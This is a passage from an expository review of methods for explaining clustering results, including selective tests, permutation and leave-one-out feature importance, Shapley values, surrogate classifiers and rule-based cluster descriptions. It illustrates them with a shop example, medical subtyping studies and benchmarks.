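The result also casts some doubt on the 2023 paper, in which Chen and Gao reported that their single-gene test found about as many differences as the ordinary test in a mixture of four cell types. They had estimated the covariance from the spread within clusters, and they later found that this kind of estimate inflates false positives.

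The new test gave sensible results on real data. It found no significant difference between two clusters formed from 75 negative reviews of birth-control drugs (p = 0.14, compared with about 10⁻¹³ for the ordinary test), but it did find differences between reviews of drugs for depression, acne and birth control. The test assumes independent cases and bell-shaped noise, and it gave too many false positives after hierarchical clustering when the noise had heavier tails. It also needs more cases than features, so Chen and Gao first reduced their gene data to 10 or 20 principal components. The test can therefore support the claim that two clusters differ, but it doesn't identify individual marker genes.

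*Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) addresses the loss of power by adding randomness to the clustering itself. The analyst must accept a slightly randomised tree, but the tests work with any measure of distance between clusters and detect real differences more often than the earlier selective tests do.

Bi and colleagues object more broadly that these corrections cover only one step of a much longer analysis. A biologist typically selects the most variable genes, compresses them, builds a graph of similar cells, tries several settings, merges some clusters and then picks a comparison that looks interesting. A test that corrects for the final clustering doesn't account for these other choices. An alternative method, ClusterDE, generates artificial data with a single group, runs the clustering and marker tests on them, and uses the resulting false discoveries as a baseline. It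 can handle a complicated analysis, but only if the artificial data reproduce whatever creates false differences in the real data.

The selective tests check whether the underlying means of the two clusters differ, so even a valid, significant result doesn't prove that there are distinct groups. If customers' usual spending varies continuously, with no gaps, the people at the top still have higher underlying means than those at the bottom, and a sufficiently powerful test will detect the difference.

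### What a description may claim

A retailer might object that none of this matters because it only wants to know what its segments look like. That aim is legitimate, since much clustering is exploratory and an analyst who could only test hypotheses fixed in advance would find few new ones. Neufeld and her co-authors quote the statistician John Tukey, who asked "How can an undetected criminal be put on trial?" in defence of exploration.

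In the bell-curve example, the shop can say without a test that one segment averages 116 euros and the other 84. It can also predict that, if it fixes its border at 100 euros and spending habits stay the same, future customers above the border will spend about 32 euros more on average than those below. The difference is a fact about the two sides of the border, and it holds whether or not there are two kinds of customer. Bi and colleagues distinguish the underlying means of the particular cases in a cluster from the average of everyone a fixed rule would place there, and both from the average of a hidden type that the cluster is supposed to represent.

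A description may therefore report averages, ranges and overlaps, including those of features that the algorithm never received. It should name the dataset, the algorithm and the number of clusters, because other choices could produce different segments. It should not include an ordinary p-value, which readers could mistake for evidence that the groups exist apart from the algorithm's division. Readers also cannot infer from the description which features the algorithm used, or that changing one of them would make a customer resemble the other segment.

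Analysts most often go beyond what a description supports when they name a cluster. Chen and Gao mention analysts who label a segment "outdoorsy customers". If its members buy more tents than other people, the label is convenient shorthand for that fact. It becomes a causal claim once the shop assumes that a love of the outdoors explains what they buy and sends them offers on that basis.

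## Measuring importance by disturbing or removing a feature

An analyst can test whether a clustering relies on a feature by scrambling the feature's values and counting how many cases change clusters. The analyst can also remove the feature and check how well the others recover the clusters.

### Counting the cases that change cluster

Ellis and colleagues call their shuffling score G2PC, short for global permutation percent change. For feature j and N cases, it is the share of cases that reassignment puts in a different cluster after the shuffle:

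G2PC(j) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f(x̃ᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ)]

Here f is the assignment rule, xᵢ is a case, x̃ᵢ is the same case after the shuffle, and the bracket equals 1 if the two labels differ and 0 otherwise. A single shuffle may be unusual, so Ellis and colleagues repeat the procedure 100 times.

In the shop example, shuffling spending gives each of the six customers a spending figure drawn at random from the six on record. Averaged over all possible shuffles, shuffling spending moves 44 per cent of the customers to a different cluster, and shuffling the number of categories moves 33 per cent.

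For the local version, L2PC (local perturbation percent change), the analyst makes M copies of a single case, replaces feature j in each copy with the value from another randomly chosen case, and reports the share of copies that change cluster. Ellis and colleagues use 30 copies and again repeat the procedure 100 times.

For the customer at (3, 4), the analyst can try all six observed values of each feature. If the customer keeps her four categories, she stays in A with a spending of 1 or 3, moves to C with 5 or 7 and moves to B with 9 or 11. She changes cluster in four of six cases, so the L2PC of spending is 67 per cent. If she keeps her spending instead, she stays in A with two categories, the value for four of the shoppers. She moves to C with five categories, the value for the other two, because her squared distance is then 9 to C's centre and 10 to A's. The L2PC of categories is therefore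 33 per cent.

The average of L2PC over all cases is close to G2PC, since both methods give each case a random value from the same column. Ellis and colleagues also suggest testing whether a feature's L2PC differs significantly from zero across the repeats. But the repeats contain no new data, so with enough of them any score above zero would be significant.

A G2PC score is hard to interpret without knowing the sizes of the clusters. Suppose one feature completely determines the cluster. A case then changes cluster only if its new value comes from a member of another cluster, so the expected score is 1 − Σ p², where p is each cluster's share of the cases. This gives 67 per cent for three equal clusters and 50 per cent for two, but only 9.5 per cent if one cluster holds 95 per cent of the cases and the other 5 per cent. A score of about 9 per cent can therefore indicate a minor feature when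 the clusters are equal in size, or the only feature that matters when one cluster is much larger than the other.

Shuffling detects features that a comparison of averages misses. In the earlier example of weekday and weekend spending, shuffling either number reverses its sign for about half of the customers, so each has a G2PC of about 50 per cent.

### Five algorithms and a set of brain scans

Ellis and colleagues first tried the scores on artificial data. One dataset has five features and two clusters of 50 cases. Every feature has a standard deviation of 1 within each cluster, and the cluster means differ by 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0 across the five features, so the features should rank in that order. They standardised the features, which gives each the same overall spread, and ran k-means, fuzzy c-means (a relative of k-means with soft labels), hierarchical clustering, a Gaussian mixture and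 DBSCAN.

The scores generally fell from the first feature to the fifth, as intended, but their sizes varied greatly between algorithms. Shuffling the first feature moved about 30 per cent of the cases for the Gaussian mixture and DBSCAN, but only 2 to 5 per cent for the other three algorithms.

Ellis and colleagues report that some algorithms are more sensitive than others without explaining why, but the design of the data suggests a reason. After standardisation, the squared gaps between the two k-means centres are about 3.8, 3.6, 3.2, 2 and 0. Shuffling the first feature gives about half of the cases a value from the other cluster. The squared gaps for the other features total 8.8, against 3.8 for the shuffled one, so nearly all of these cases stay in their old cluster and the expected G2PC is about 2 per cent. A Gaussian mixture measures gaps relative to the spread within the clusters,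 which makes the squared gaps 64, 36, 16, 4 and 0. The first feature now slightly outweighs all the others together (64 against 56), and the expected G2PC is about 32 per cent.

The second feature's low score in the Gaussian mixture is misleading. Its means are six standard deviations apart, so it could sort the cases almost perfectly on its own, but its expected G2PC is below 1 per cent because the first feature outweighs it. The high scores for DBSCAN probably have a different cause. An altered case is often farther than the radius from every core point and becomes noise, which counts as a change of cluster.

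A second artificial dataset had four clusters and five features, three of which separated the clusters well and two poorly. The first three features scored much higher with all five algorithms. With the Gaussian mixture and hierarchical clustering, however, the fifth feature had a much higher average L2PC than the fourth, although it separates the clusters less. Ellis and colleagues suspect that these two algorithms had found spurious clusters.

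The scores worked less well on the brain scans of 311 people. Each of the 1,378 features measures how closely the activity of two brain components rises and falls together. DBSCAN classified everyone as noise. The other algorithms found two clusters, but shuffling one feature at a time had little effect, as expected when the other 1,377 are unchanged. Ellis and colleagues then grouped the features by the brain networks they connect and shuffled each group together. This gave clear scores for k-means and fuzzy c-means. Connections between the auditory and cognitive-control networks were among the most important for both.

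They also interpret these scores as clues to how schizophrenia arises. That goes too far, because the scores explain clusters that coincide only loosely with the illness. The k-means clusters matched the diagnoses for 64 per cent of the people and the fuzzy clusters for 69 per cent, while labelling everyone healthy would have been right for 51 per cent.

The local scores may be more useful here. Only a minority of people changed cluster when the researchers altered their values, and those people probably lie near the border. With fuzzy c-means, most of the sensitive members of the cluster dominated by schizophrenia were healthy controls. A high L2PC may therefore help identify doubtful assignments.

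### Large clusters and small ones

G2PC counts cases, so a large cluster influences it more than a small one. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore treat it as one option within a more general method. The analyst clusters the data D, shuffles a set of features S, reassigns the shuffled data D̃ to the existing clusters and compares the old labels with the new ones:

PFIC(S) = h(f(D), f(D̃))

In permutation feature importance for clustering (PFIC), h can be any measure of agreement between two sets of labels. PFIC repeats the shuffle and takes the median.

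Their usual choice for h is the F1 score, a measure used to evaluate classifiers. For a single cluster, let R be the share of its original members that remain after the shuffle, and P the share of its members after the shuffle that were there before. Then F1 = 2PR/(P + R), which equals 1 if the membership does not change. A low F1 therefore indicates an important feature, whereas a low G2PC indicates an unimportant one.

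There are two ways to combine the clusters into one number. Macro F1 is the plain average of the cluster scores. Micro F1 pools the counts of all clusters before calculating P and R. A case that moves is one departure for its old cluster and one arrival for its new one, so the pooled P and R both equal the share of cases that stayed. Micro F1 is therefore exactly 1 − G2PC. (The appendix of the paper instead defines the micro score as an average of cluster scores weighted by size, for which the equality does not generally hold.)

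Scholbeck and colleagues show the difference on simulated data with one cluster of 60 cases and three clusters of 20. The first of two features defines three of the four clusters. Micro F1 was 0.58 for both features, so G2PC would rate them equally important. Macro F1 was 0.43 for the first feature and 0.64 for the second.

Macro scores can also be similar for features that define different clusters. In another simulation, with three clusters, macro F1 showed no clear difference between two features, at 0.62 after shuffling the first and 0.66 after shuffling the second. But each feature defined a different cluster. Shuffling the first reduced F1 to 0.24 for the first cluster and only to 0.86 for the third, while shuffling the second left the first cluster unchanged at 1.00 and reduced the third to 0.26.

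The shop's clusters show the same pattern. The table gives the expected share of customers who leave their cluster after a shuffle.

| Shuffled feature | Cluster A | Cluster B | Cluster C | All customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 50% | 50% | 33% | 44% |
| Number of categories | 17% | 17% | 67% | 33% |

Spending has the higher score overall, but membership of C depends twice as much on the number of categories as on spending. A manager planning a campaign for C would draw the wrong conclusion from the last column.

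The software manual page *SMART* recommends macro averaging when clusters differ in size. This suits an analyst who considers every cluster equally interesting, but it gives a cluster of five outliers as much weight as a cluster of 5,000 customers. Reporting the clusters separately avoids having to choose how to weight them, and there is little reason not to do this when there are only a few.

### Curves for one case and for all

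Scholbeck and colleagues also adapt the individual conditional expectation curve to show a case's cluster label at each value of the chosen feature. The shop's customer, who buys from four categories, is assigned to cluster A up to 36.25 euros, C from there to 83.75 euros, and B above that. With soft labels, each cluster has its own curve, which shows how the case's degree of membership changes.

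Averaging the individual curves gives a version of partial dependence. Hard labels can't be meaningfully averaged, so Scholbeck and colleagues use the most common label and plot the share of cases with that label.

As in supervised learning, the average can hide opposite effects. In one simulation by Scholbeck and colleagues, a feature seemed to have little effect on membership of a cluster because the individual curves varied widely and cancelled out, leaving the average curve almost flat. Cases from the same original cluster reacted alike, so the researchers added a separate average for each original cluster.

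Another weakness of the majority version is that its result depends on which spending values the analyst tries. At each of the six observed values, the majority label is A or B, because the four shoppers with two categories outnumber the two with five. Cluster C never appears, although it contains a third of the shoppers. On a finer grid, C is the majority label between about 51 and 69 euros, but no shopper's spending falls in that range.

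Scholbeck and his co-authors published a revised version of this work in 2023, renaming the permutation score SMART and the curves IDEA. In his dissertation, *Bridging Gaps in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Scholbeck (2024) concedes that nobody has yet evaluated the approach well enough to judge how well it works in practice. *FACT* (Funk, Scholbeck and Casalicchio, 2024) provides both methods as a package for the statistical language R. The package was still at version 0.1.1, from March 2024, when the R archive listed faults to fix by November 2025.

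### Correlated features and impossible cases

Ellis and colleagues warn that when features are strongly correlated, shuffling creates impossible combinations that can make their scores unreliable. Scholbeck and colleagues accept that such combinations are a problem for supervised models, but argue that clustering has no predictive model whose performance could suffer. In their view, an analyst can therefore fill the whole space with artificial cases, which helps to reveal the borders between clusters.

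This is convincing for the curves. The k-means rule assigns every possible point to its nearest centre, and there are no true labels, so the assignment cannot be wrong. The finer grid in the shop example revealed a region of C that the observed values missed.

It is less convincing for importance scores, which average over the altered cases. Suppose the shop adds loyalty points to the clustering, at one point per euro and on the same scale as spending. K-means still finds A, B and C, but the G2PC of spending drops from 44 to 33 per cent because a customer's unchanged points can keep her in her old cluster. Points also score 33 per cent. If the analyst shuffles the two features together, so that they always match, 67 per cent of the customers change cluster, the most that three equal clusters allow.

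All of the 33 per cent comes from impossible customers. One spends 110 euros but has only 10 points. K-means places her in C, the cluster of medium spenders who buy from five categories, although she buys from two. The assignment is correct according to the rule, but no real customer could receive it. A score made up of such assignments describes the rule accurately but gives a poor idea of what separates the actual customers.

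Correlation of this kind is normal in clustering, because two features that separate the same clusters are correlated across the whole dataset even if they are unrelated within each cluster. In the first artificial dataset of Ellis and colleagues, the top two features have a correlation of about 0.92. When clusters are more distinct, more of the shuffled cases fall into the gaps between them.

The consequences depend on the algorithm. DBSCAN tends to label cases in the gaps as noise, which raises the score. With hierarchical clustering, their label depends on the assignment rule the explainer added. If a trained classifier assigns the cases, Scholbeck and colleagues' argument no longer applies, because the classifier is a predictive model with little or no training data in the gaps.

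Ellis and colleagues recommend shuffling correlated features as a group, as they did with the brain scans. This removes the impossible combinations within a group, though not those between groups. It also requires someone to choose the groups, and the resulting score can't be divided among the features. The 67 per cent for spending and points together does not reveal which of the two the shop could leave out. (It could leave out either.)

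### Removing the feature instead

Cluster LOCO, which He and Allen proposed in June 2026, adapts leave-one-feature-out importance to clustering and avoids shuffling. It replaces prediction error with generalizability error, which measures how badly clusters found in one part of the data predict clusters found in another.

In the simpler version, Cluster LOCO-Split, the analyst takes five steps:

1. Divide the cases at random into a training half and a calibration half.
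2. Cluster each half separately, using all features.
3. Train a classifier to predict the cluster labels of the training half.
4. Let it predict the labels of the calibration half, and compare these with the clusters actually found there. The disagreement is the generalizability error.
5. Train another classifier without feature j and measure its error in the same way.

The score of feature j is the increase in error:

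Δ(j) = Error(z, f₋ⱼ) − Error(z, f)

Here z stands for the labels found in the calibration half, f for the classifier with all features and f₋ⱼ for the one without j. He and Allen usually measure disagreement with the negative of the adjusted Rand index. This index measures how often two clusterings agree on putting a pair of cases together or apart, corrected for chance. It equals 1 for identical clusterings and is about 0 for unrelated ones, and the numbering of the clusters does not affect it. With an error computed separately for each case, features can also be scored for single clusters.

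He and Allen introduce the method as removing a feature and measuring how much the clustering changes. The split version is narrower because it clusters each half only once, with every feature included, and leaves feature j out of only the classifier. The score therefore shows whether the remaining features are enough to predict clusters that j helped to form, not which clusters the algorithm would find without j.

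A high score also does not show that the clusters are real. For the 200 customers whose spending follows a single bell curve, k-means cuts both halves of the data near 100 euros, so the classifier predicts roughly nine out of ten labels correctly. Without spending, it can only guess, so spending gets a high score even though there are no groups. With several equally spread features, k-means would often cut the two halves in different directions and the scores would shrink, so the method offers some protection. He and Allen say that analysts should choose and validate a clustering before they apply the method.

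One could also remove a feature, cluster again and see how an existing measure of cluster quality changes. He and Allen considered two such measures. The silhouette score compares each case's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster, so it favours compact, well-separated clusters and penalises those shaped like crescents or rings. Stability scores measure how much the clusters change when the analyst resamples the data. In He and Allen's view, the change in such a score after removing a feature mostly reflects how sensitive the algorithm is.

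They compared the options on a small artificial dataset with three clusters shaped like interlaced half circles. Three features defined the clusters, in a known order of importance, and two were noise. Only Cluster LOCO-Split separated the three from the noise and ranked them correctly. It used spectral clustering, which can follow curved shapes and recovered the clusters perfectly (an adjusted Rand index of 1). The existing importance scores, including a permutation score and a Shapley score, used k-means or similar algorithms and often rated the noise features highly.

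This comparison partly tests the clustering algorithms. K-means reached an index of only 0.40, so its clusters were largely wrong. If noise influenced them, a faithful explanation of k-means should assign the noise high importance. The silhouette and stability variants allow a fairer comparison because He and Allen ran them with spectral clustering too.

### Many small samples

Cluster LOCO-Split uses only half of the data for each clustering, which makes it unstable when a cluster is small. Like the supervised method it is based on, it also underestimates the importance of correlated features.

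He and Allen's second version, Cluster LOCO-MP, uses minipatches, which are small random samples of both cases and features. In the main simulations they drew 5,000, each with a fifth of the cases and a fifth of the features. They cluster each minipatch, match its cluster numbers to a reference clustering and train a classifier on it. Each case's final label is the cluster it receives most often. To predict that label, they combine the classifiers from the roughly 4,000 minipatches that did not contain the case, then predict again using only the roughly 3,200 that also lacked feature j. The feature's score is the difference in error between the two predictions. In this version, the clustering itself also runs without the feature.

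Minipatches help with correlated features because a minipatch that leaves out a feature usually leaves out its substitute too. He and Allen conclude that the score is no longer sensitive to correlation, but a count suggests that this depends on the number of substitutes. If a feature is unique, 20 per cent of the minipatches contain its information, and excluding it leaves none. If it has one exact copy, 36 per cent contain at least one of the two, and excluding the feature leaves 20 per cent, so the loss is only slightly smaller. With ten identical features, excluding one lowers the figure from 89 to 87 per cent, so each again looks almost dispensable. Large groups of genes that rise and fall together could have this problem.

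The running time of spectral clustering grows with the cube of the number of cases, so clustering 5,000 minipatches, each with a fifth of the cases, takes about 5,000 × 0.2³ = 40 times as long as clustering the full data once. This is still far less than clustering again without each of 1,000 features, and the minipatches can run in parallel. When only the top features matter, a variant called Cluster LOCO-RAMPART repeatedly discards the lower-ranked half of the features and recomputes the scores until few enough remain.

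He and Allen tested both variants on simulated data with seven clusters, 3,500 cases, ten informative features and between 10 and 990 noise features. They counted how many of the ten informative features each method placed in its top ten, averaged over 100 datasets. For bell-shaped clusters, Cluster LOCO found nearly all ten with up to 500 features in total and slightly fewer with 1,000. Two scores designed for k-means also did well on these clusters, while the permutation and Shapley scores did worst. Cluster LOCO's advantage was clearest for skewed or crescent-shaped clusters. For skewed clusters, another method, IMPACC, matched or beat it only when at most 5 per cent of the features were informative.

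The test on real data used 700 blood cells and 765 genes. Other researchers had assigned the cell types by comparing each cell with purified samples, so the types did not come from clustering. For each of ten clusters, He and Allen took the ten highest-ranked genes and checked them against published lists of marker genes. The table shows their counts summed over all ten clusters.

| Method | Clustering algorithm | Markers of the right cell type (of 100 genes) | Markers of other cell types (of 100 genes) |
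|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster LOCO-MP | Hierarchical | 27 | 22 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | K-means, rewritten as a neural network | 16 | 21 |
| Ordinary test for differing genes | Louvain | 21 | 32 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation traces a neural network's output back to its inputs. Louvain is an algorithm that biologists often use to cluster cells. Cluster LOCO-MP found the most correct markers overall, but it found none for four of the five types of T cell. For dendritic cells, it found five, while the ordinary test found eight.

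Each method explained a different clustering, so the table can't show how much of the difference is due to the explanations. He and Allen acknowledge that hierarchical clustering matched the cell types better than k-means, which by itself makes the important genes from hierarchical clustering easier to interpret. Marker lists also test only indirectly whether a clustering relies on a gene, since a gene can mark a cell type well without affecting the clustering. The simulations are better evidence because their informative features are known.

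Cluster LOCO gives scores for a whole clustering or for one cluster, but not for a single case. The shop could use it to learn which features support cluster A in general, but not why this customer is in it.

### Shapley values for clusters

Shapley values can also explain a single case, such as the shop's customer's membership of cluster A. The starting point is the share of shoppers in A, one third, and the end point is 100 per cent. With her own spending and borrowed categories, she is in A four times out of six, or 67 per cent. With her own categories and borrowed spending, she is in A twice out of six, or 33 per cent. Spending therefore adds 33 percentage points if it is added first and 67 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 50. Categories add nothing if they are added first and 33 points if they are added second, so their value is about 17.

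The features' contributions when added second, 67 and 33, equal her L2PC scores. L2PC measures what a feature adds when all the others are already known, so a feature with a good substitute can score close to zero. Shapley values also count what a feature adds before its substitutes are known, so two interchangeable features share the credit.

*Feature Importance for Clustering*, a conference paper, proposes two scores for algorithms that represent each cluster by a typical point, or prototype. 

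*Feature Importance for Clustering* presents two methods. The simpler one measures how much the distances between the prototypes change when the analyst averages a feature out. The other, as He and Allen describe it, calculates Shapley values for fuzzy c-means.

He and Allen's poor results for the Shapley score are only weak evidence against Shapley values themselves. The half-circle data has five features, few enough for an exact calculation, but the score explained a clustering from fuzzy c-means, which cannot follow curved shapes. In the larger simulations an exact calculation would have taken too long, so they used an approximation with only 20 iterations. Its accuracy fell steeply as they added noise features, which they attribute to the gap between the approximate and exact values.

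## Explaining clusters through a classifier or a set of rules

An analyst can turn the clustering into a supervised problem instead of adapting an explanation method to it. The analyst clusters the data, trains a classifier to predict each case's cluster from its features, and applies SHAP or LIME to the classifier. The classifier is a surrogate for the clustering, and its fidelity is the share of cases for which it predicts the cluster the algorithm assigned. Other analysts skip importance scores and describe each cluster with a short rule, such as "spends more than 80 euros a month".

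### What a surrogate offers and what it assumes

A surrogate needs only the features and the cluster labels, so it is model-agnostic. It can assign altered cases to clusters even when the original algorithm is transductive and cannot assign new cases itself. It also usually outputs a probability for each cluster, which gives SHAP and LIME the continuous score that k-means lacks. Every method for explaining supervised models can then be applied to the surrogate, including counterfactual search.

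The analyst has to assume that the classifier reproduces the clustering closely, and that models with the same output assign labels on the same basis. The shop example shows that even a perfect copy can assign them on a quite different basis. One decision tree puts customers who spend up to 40 euros in A, those who spend between 40 and 80 euros in C, and the rest in B. Another puts everyone who buys from more than 3.5 categories in C and splits the others at 60 euros. Both trees reproduce all six labels. The usual criterion for choosing a tree's first split gives the two options the same score, so the analyst gets one of the trees by chance.

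The table gives the expected share of customers who change cluster when the analyst shuffles a feature. It also gives the cluster of the new customer, who spends 30 euros and buys from four categories.

| Model | Spending shuffled | Categories shuffled | New customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 44% | 33% | A |
| Tree that uses only spending | 67% | 0% | A |
| Tree that starts with categories | 33% | 44% | C |

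Each row is accurate for its own model, but neither tree gives the right scores for k-means. One tree doesn't use the number of categories, and in the other it is the more important feature.

The models differ only on combinations of values that no real customer has. The six spending values and two category counts form 12 combinations, and the spending tree differs from k-means on four of them and the other tree on two. LIME and Kernel SHAP use such invented cases, so measuring fidelity only on real customers does not check the predictions that the explanation uses.

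A surrogate is often unnecessary for k-means, because the squared distances already show how much each feature contributes to an assignment. Surrogates are more useful for algorithms without an assignment rule. But those algorithms don't assign altered cases to clusters, so nobody can check whether the surrogate assigns them correctly.

### High fidelity is easy to reach

Ellis and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict the k-means clusters of the 311 people in their brain-scan study. Its AUC on people held out from training was 99.86 per cent, compared with 99.48 per cent when the clusters came from fuzzy c-means. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen member of a cluster a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing would yield 50 per cent.

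Such a result is almost inevitable. K-means places a case x in the cluster with centre a rather than b if ‖x − a‖² < ‖x − b‖². The ‖x‖² terms cancel, which leaves 2(b − a)·x < ‖b‖² − ‖a‖². This condition is linear in the features, so k-means with two clusters produces a linear classifier, and a logistic regression only has to find the same boundary.

Fidelity measures how easily a classifier can learn the border between clusters, not whether the clusters are real. The logistic regression copied the k-means clusters almost perfectly, but those clusters matched the diagnoses for only 64 per cent of the people. Similarly, k-means cut a single bell curve of spending into two clusters, which a classifier with one threshold can reproduce almost without error. Treating high fidelity as evidence for separate groups is another form of double dipping.

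Ellis and colleagues also compared the logistic regression classifier's explanation with their own permutation scores and took the similarity as support for the scores. However, for k-means, the permutation scores ranked connections between the sensorimotor and default-mode networks among the most important, while the classifier gave them little weight. The classifier was trained on 1,378 features from about 200 people, so many different sets of weights could have separated the clusters equally well.

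### Patient subtypes

Medical researchers use surrogates to describe subtypes of patients. In *Physiologic phenotypes in blunt thoracic aortic injury*, Jenkins, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2026) studied 1,375 people whose aorta, the body's main artery, was injured in the chest. They ran k-means on eleven measurements taken at admission and named the three clusters Stable, Shock and Neurologically Compromised. About 7 per cent of the Stable patients died in hospital, compared with about 18 per cent in each of the other two. The silhouette score was only 0.23, on a scale where 1 means clear separation and values near 0 mean overlap.

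The surrogate was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, and it predicted 91.7 per cent of the held-out labels correctly. Blood pressure, lactate (which rises when tissues lack oxygen) and heart rate had average absolute SHAP values of 1.16, 0.87 and 0.85, and no other feature exceeded 0.14.

Jenkins and colleagues suggest that the subtypes could help doctors estimate a patient's prognosis. They recommend studies of earlier surgery or targeted resuscitation for Shock patients, and of more selective and possibly later repair for patients with severe brain injuries. They call their findings hypothesis-generating, but interpret the high fidelity as a sign that the clusters are learnable patterns "rather than artifacts of the clustering algorithm". This contradicts their remark that high fidelity was expected because the classifier received the same variables as k-means.

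The SHAP values show that the name of the Neurologically Compromised cluster is misleading. The Glasgow Coma Score, which runs from 3 for deep coma to 15 for full alertness, had a SHAP value of only 0.14. Its median was 14 in both this cluster and the Shock cluster, and the middle half of patients ranged from 3 to 15 in both. The researchers defend the name by saying that the cluster combines neurological and circulatory problems. A doctor who saw only the name would probably expect a much larger difference in consciousness between the two clusters.

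The table of medians shows this too, so the surrogate was not needed to discover it. The researchers had also assigned every patient in the final analysis to the nearest of three known centres. They could have explained that rule exactly, whereas the surrogate disagreed with it for one in 12 held-out patients. They refitted the surrogate 200 times on resampled data and got similar rankings, which shows that XGBoost's ranking is fairly stable but not that it matches that of k-means. SHAP also can't show how missing data shaped the clusters. When the researchers formed the clusters, they filled gaps in the data with medians, and 292 patients lacked more than half of the measurements.

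Landoll, Strassmann and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven subphenotyping of severe ARDS patients requiring VV-ECMO*, used the same method on 598 people with severe lung failure whose blood was being oxygenated by a machine outside the body. They clustered the patients using 26 measurements from the first 48 hours of this treatment. SHAP ranked two markers of inflammation highly, along with kidney function, a clotting protein and a ventilator pressure setting. They then clustered the patients again, using smaller sets of measurements separately. Survival differed most between the clusters based on kidney and liver values, by 32 percentage points.

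They suggest that doctors could prioritise patients with severe inflammation or with kidney or liver dysfunction for extra organ support, and they call for validation at other hospitals and in trials. They also state that SHAP values show associations, not causes. A second classifier, trained to predict survival, linked lower pressure in the machine to better survival. They nevertheless wrote that optimising the pressure settings could improve outcomes, although doctors may have needed higher pressures for sicker patients.

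A faithful explanation of a cluster may reveal little. When they clustered the machine's settings, 45 patients formed a clearly separate group, distinguished by pump speed. The speeds differed because the hospital used more than one model of machine. The explanation was correct, but recognizing that the cluster had no medical meaning required knowledge of the equipment.

The features researchers leave out of the data also affect the ranking. *Predicting patient-related outcomes after atrial fibrillation ablation* describes three clusters of people treated for an irregular heartbeat, and a surrogate with an AUC of 95 per cent. Anxiety ranked first, above time since diagnosis and age. But the researchers had removed depression beforehand because it was so strongly correlated with anxiety. Anxiety's high rank may therefore reflect either condition, and a doctor should not conclude that depression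 matters less.

Some studies reverse the order and train the classifier before clustering. *Clustering of disease trajectories with explainable machine learning* credits Cooper and colleagues with introducing this approach in work on COVID-19 symptoms. They trained a classifier on a known outcome, computed each patient's SHAP values and clustered those values instead of the raw measurements. SHAP then helps form the clusters rather than explaining them afterwards, so a different outcome could produce different clusters.

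### A benchmark with planted patterns

In the medical studies, nobody knows which explanation is correct, so Connor, Jurek-Loughrey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Feature Importance*, generated 120 datasets for which they did know. Each dataset represented a single finished cluster, with 500 cases and between 10 and 100 features. All features started as independent noise. They then planted a pattern in two to four of the features, changing 80 per cent of the cases to fit it. In some datasets the chosen features were all high or all low, and in others they rose and fell together or moved in opposite directions. In the "switch" datasets, about half of the cases had high values and half had low ones.

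One study compared a random forest surrogate with permutation importance, principal component analysis and LIME. For the first two, it measured accuracy as the share of planted features ranked at the top. The random forest scored between 0.875 and 1.0, depending on the pattern, and did not get noticeably worse as the number of features grew.

The margins were much less impressive. Connor and colleagues calculated them by subtracting the highest importance of any noise feature from the lowest importance of any planted one. For two high and two low features, the average margin was 0.0012, with a standard deviation of 0.0061, so in some datasets a noise feature must have outranked a planted one. An analyst with real data wouldn't know how many features belong to the pattern, and would have no obvious importance cutoff for separating them from noise.

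Principal component analysis had perfect accuracy when the planted features rose and fell together, 0.80 when two features were high, and only 0.05 when two were low. High and low patterns are mirror images, and reversing the sign of every feature does not change the ranking, so the gap between 0.80 and 0.05 probably comes from how the researchers generated the two patterns. It is not good evidence that the method misses low values in general.

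Each rule LIME returned concerns one feature and has a weight, which is positive if the rule supports membership in the cluster. The table gives the two strongest rules for each of three patterns.

| Planted pattern | Strongest rule (weight) | Next rule (weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Two features rise and fall together | One feature is at most −0.25 (0.23) | The other is at most −0.26 (0.16) |
| One feature rises as the other falls | One feature is at most −0.19 (0.20) | The other is at most −0.17 (0.20) |
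| Both features are low | One feature is at most −0.43 (0.21) | The other is at most −0.43 (0.13) |

A reader could not tell from these rules which pattern was planted. In the middle row, a case with a low value for one feature would usually have a high value for the other, but LIME counts low values of both as evidence for the cluster.

The rules for larger patterns were also incomplete. Connor and colleagues report that LIME consistently placed key features among its top rules. But for each of the three patterns with four features, one planted feature was missing from the top four rules because another feature took up two places. For the pattern with two high and two low features, LIME gave positive weights to low values of three features, at least one of which must have been planted as high.

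Connor and colleagues conclude that none of the three methods reliably recovers how features act together. Importance scores cannot do this even in principle, because a list of two important features looks the same whether they rise together or move in opposite directions. The benchmark is also limited because no clustering algorithm formed its clusters. It therefore tests how well the methods describe a group of cases, but not whether they correctly identify the features an algorithm relied on.

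### Describing a cluster by rules

A rule can combine features explicitly. Cluster-Explorer, which Ofek (2024) presents in *Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer*, searches for rules such as "aged 16 to 35 and with 4 to 13 levels of education". It rates each rule by three numbers:

- Coverage is the share of the cluster's members that satisfy the rule.
- Separation error is the share of the cases satisfying the rule that belong to other clusters.
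- Conciseness is 1 divided by the number of conditions.

In one example from census data, a rule with three conditions applies to 370 of a cluster's 373 members and to 20 people from other clusters. Its coverage is 0.99 (370/373), its separation error is 0.05 (20/390), and its conciseness is 0.33.

To find such rules, the program first divides each numerical feature into intervals in several ways, some wide and some narrow. For categorical features, it also creates negative conditions, such as "not a husband". It then lists the conditions each case meets. For each cluster, it looks for combinations of conditions that most members share, with a technique that retailers use to find products often bought together. In the experiments, a combination had to cover at least 80 per cent of the members and have at most five conditions. If a single condition covers too few members, so does every combination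 containing it, which lets the program skip most combinations. Finally, it discards rules with a separation error above 30 per cent, along with any rule that is worse overall than another.

The method is model-agnostic and explains the clusters directly rather than explaining a surrogate. It trains a small decision tree for each cluster, but only to select promising features before the search. This step cut the average running time from 13.4 minutes to 56 seconds, with very little loss of quality.

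Ofek tested Cluster-Explorer on 98 clusterings produced by five algorithms from 19 public datasets. The overall score was the average of coverage, conciseness and 1 minus the separation error. Cluster-Explorer scored 0.84, and SkopeRules, which extracts rules from a random forest, scored 0.72. An ordinary decision tree scored 0.58 and SHAP 0.32. The comparison favours Cluster-Explorer because the score consists of the three quantities that the program optimises. SHAP does not produce rules, so Ofek converted its values into rules by joining the intervals with the highest averages. The low score is therefore weak evidence of how good SHAP's usual explanations are.

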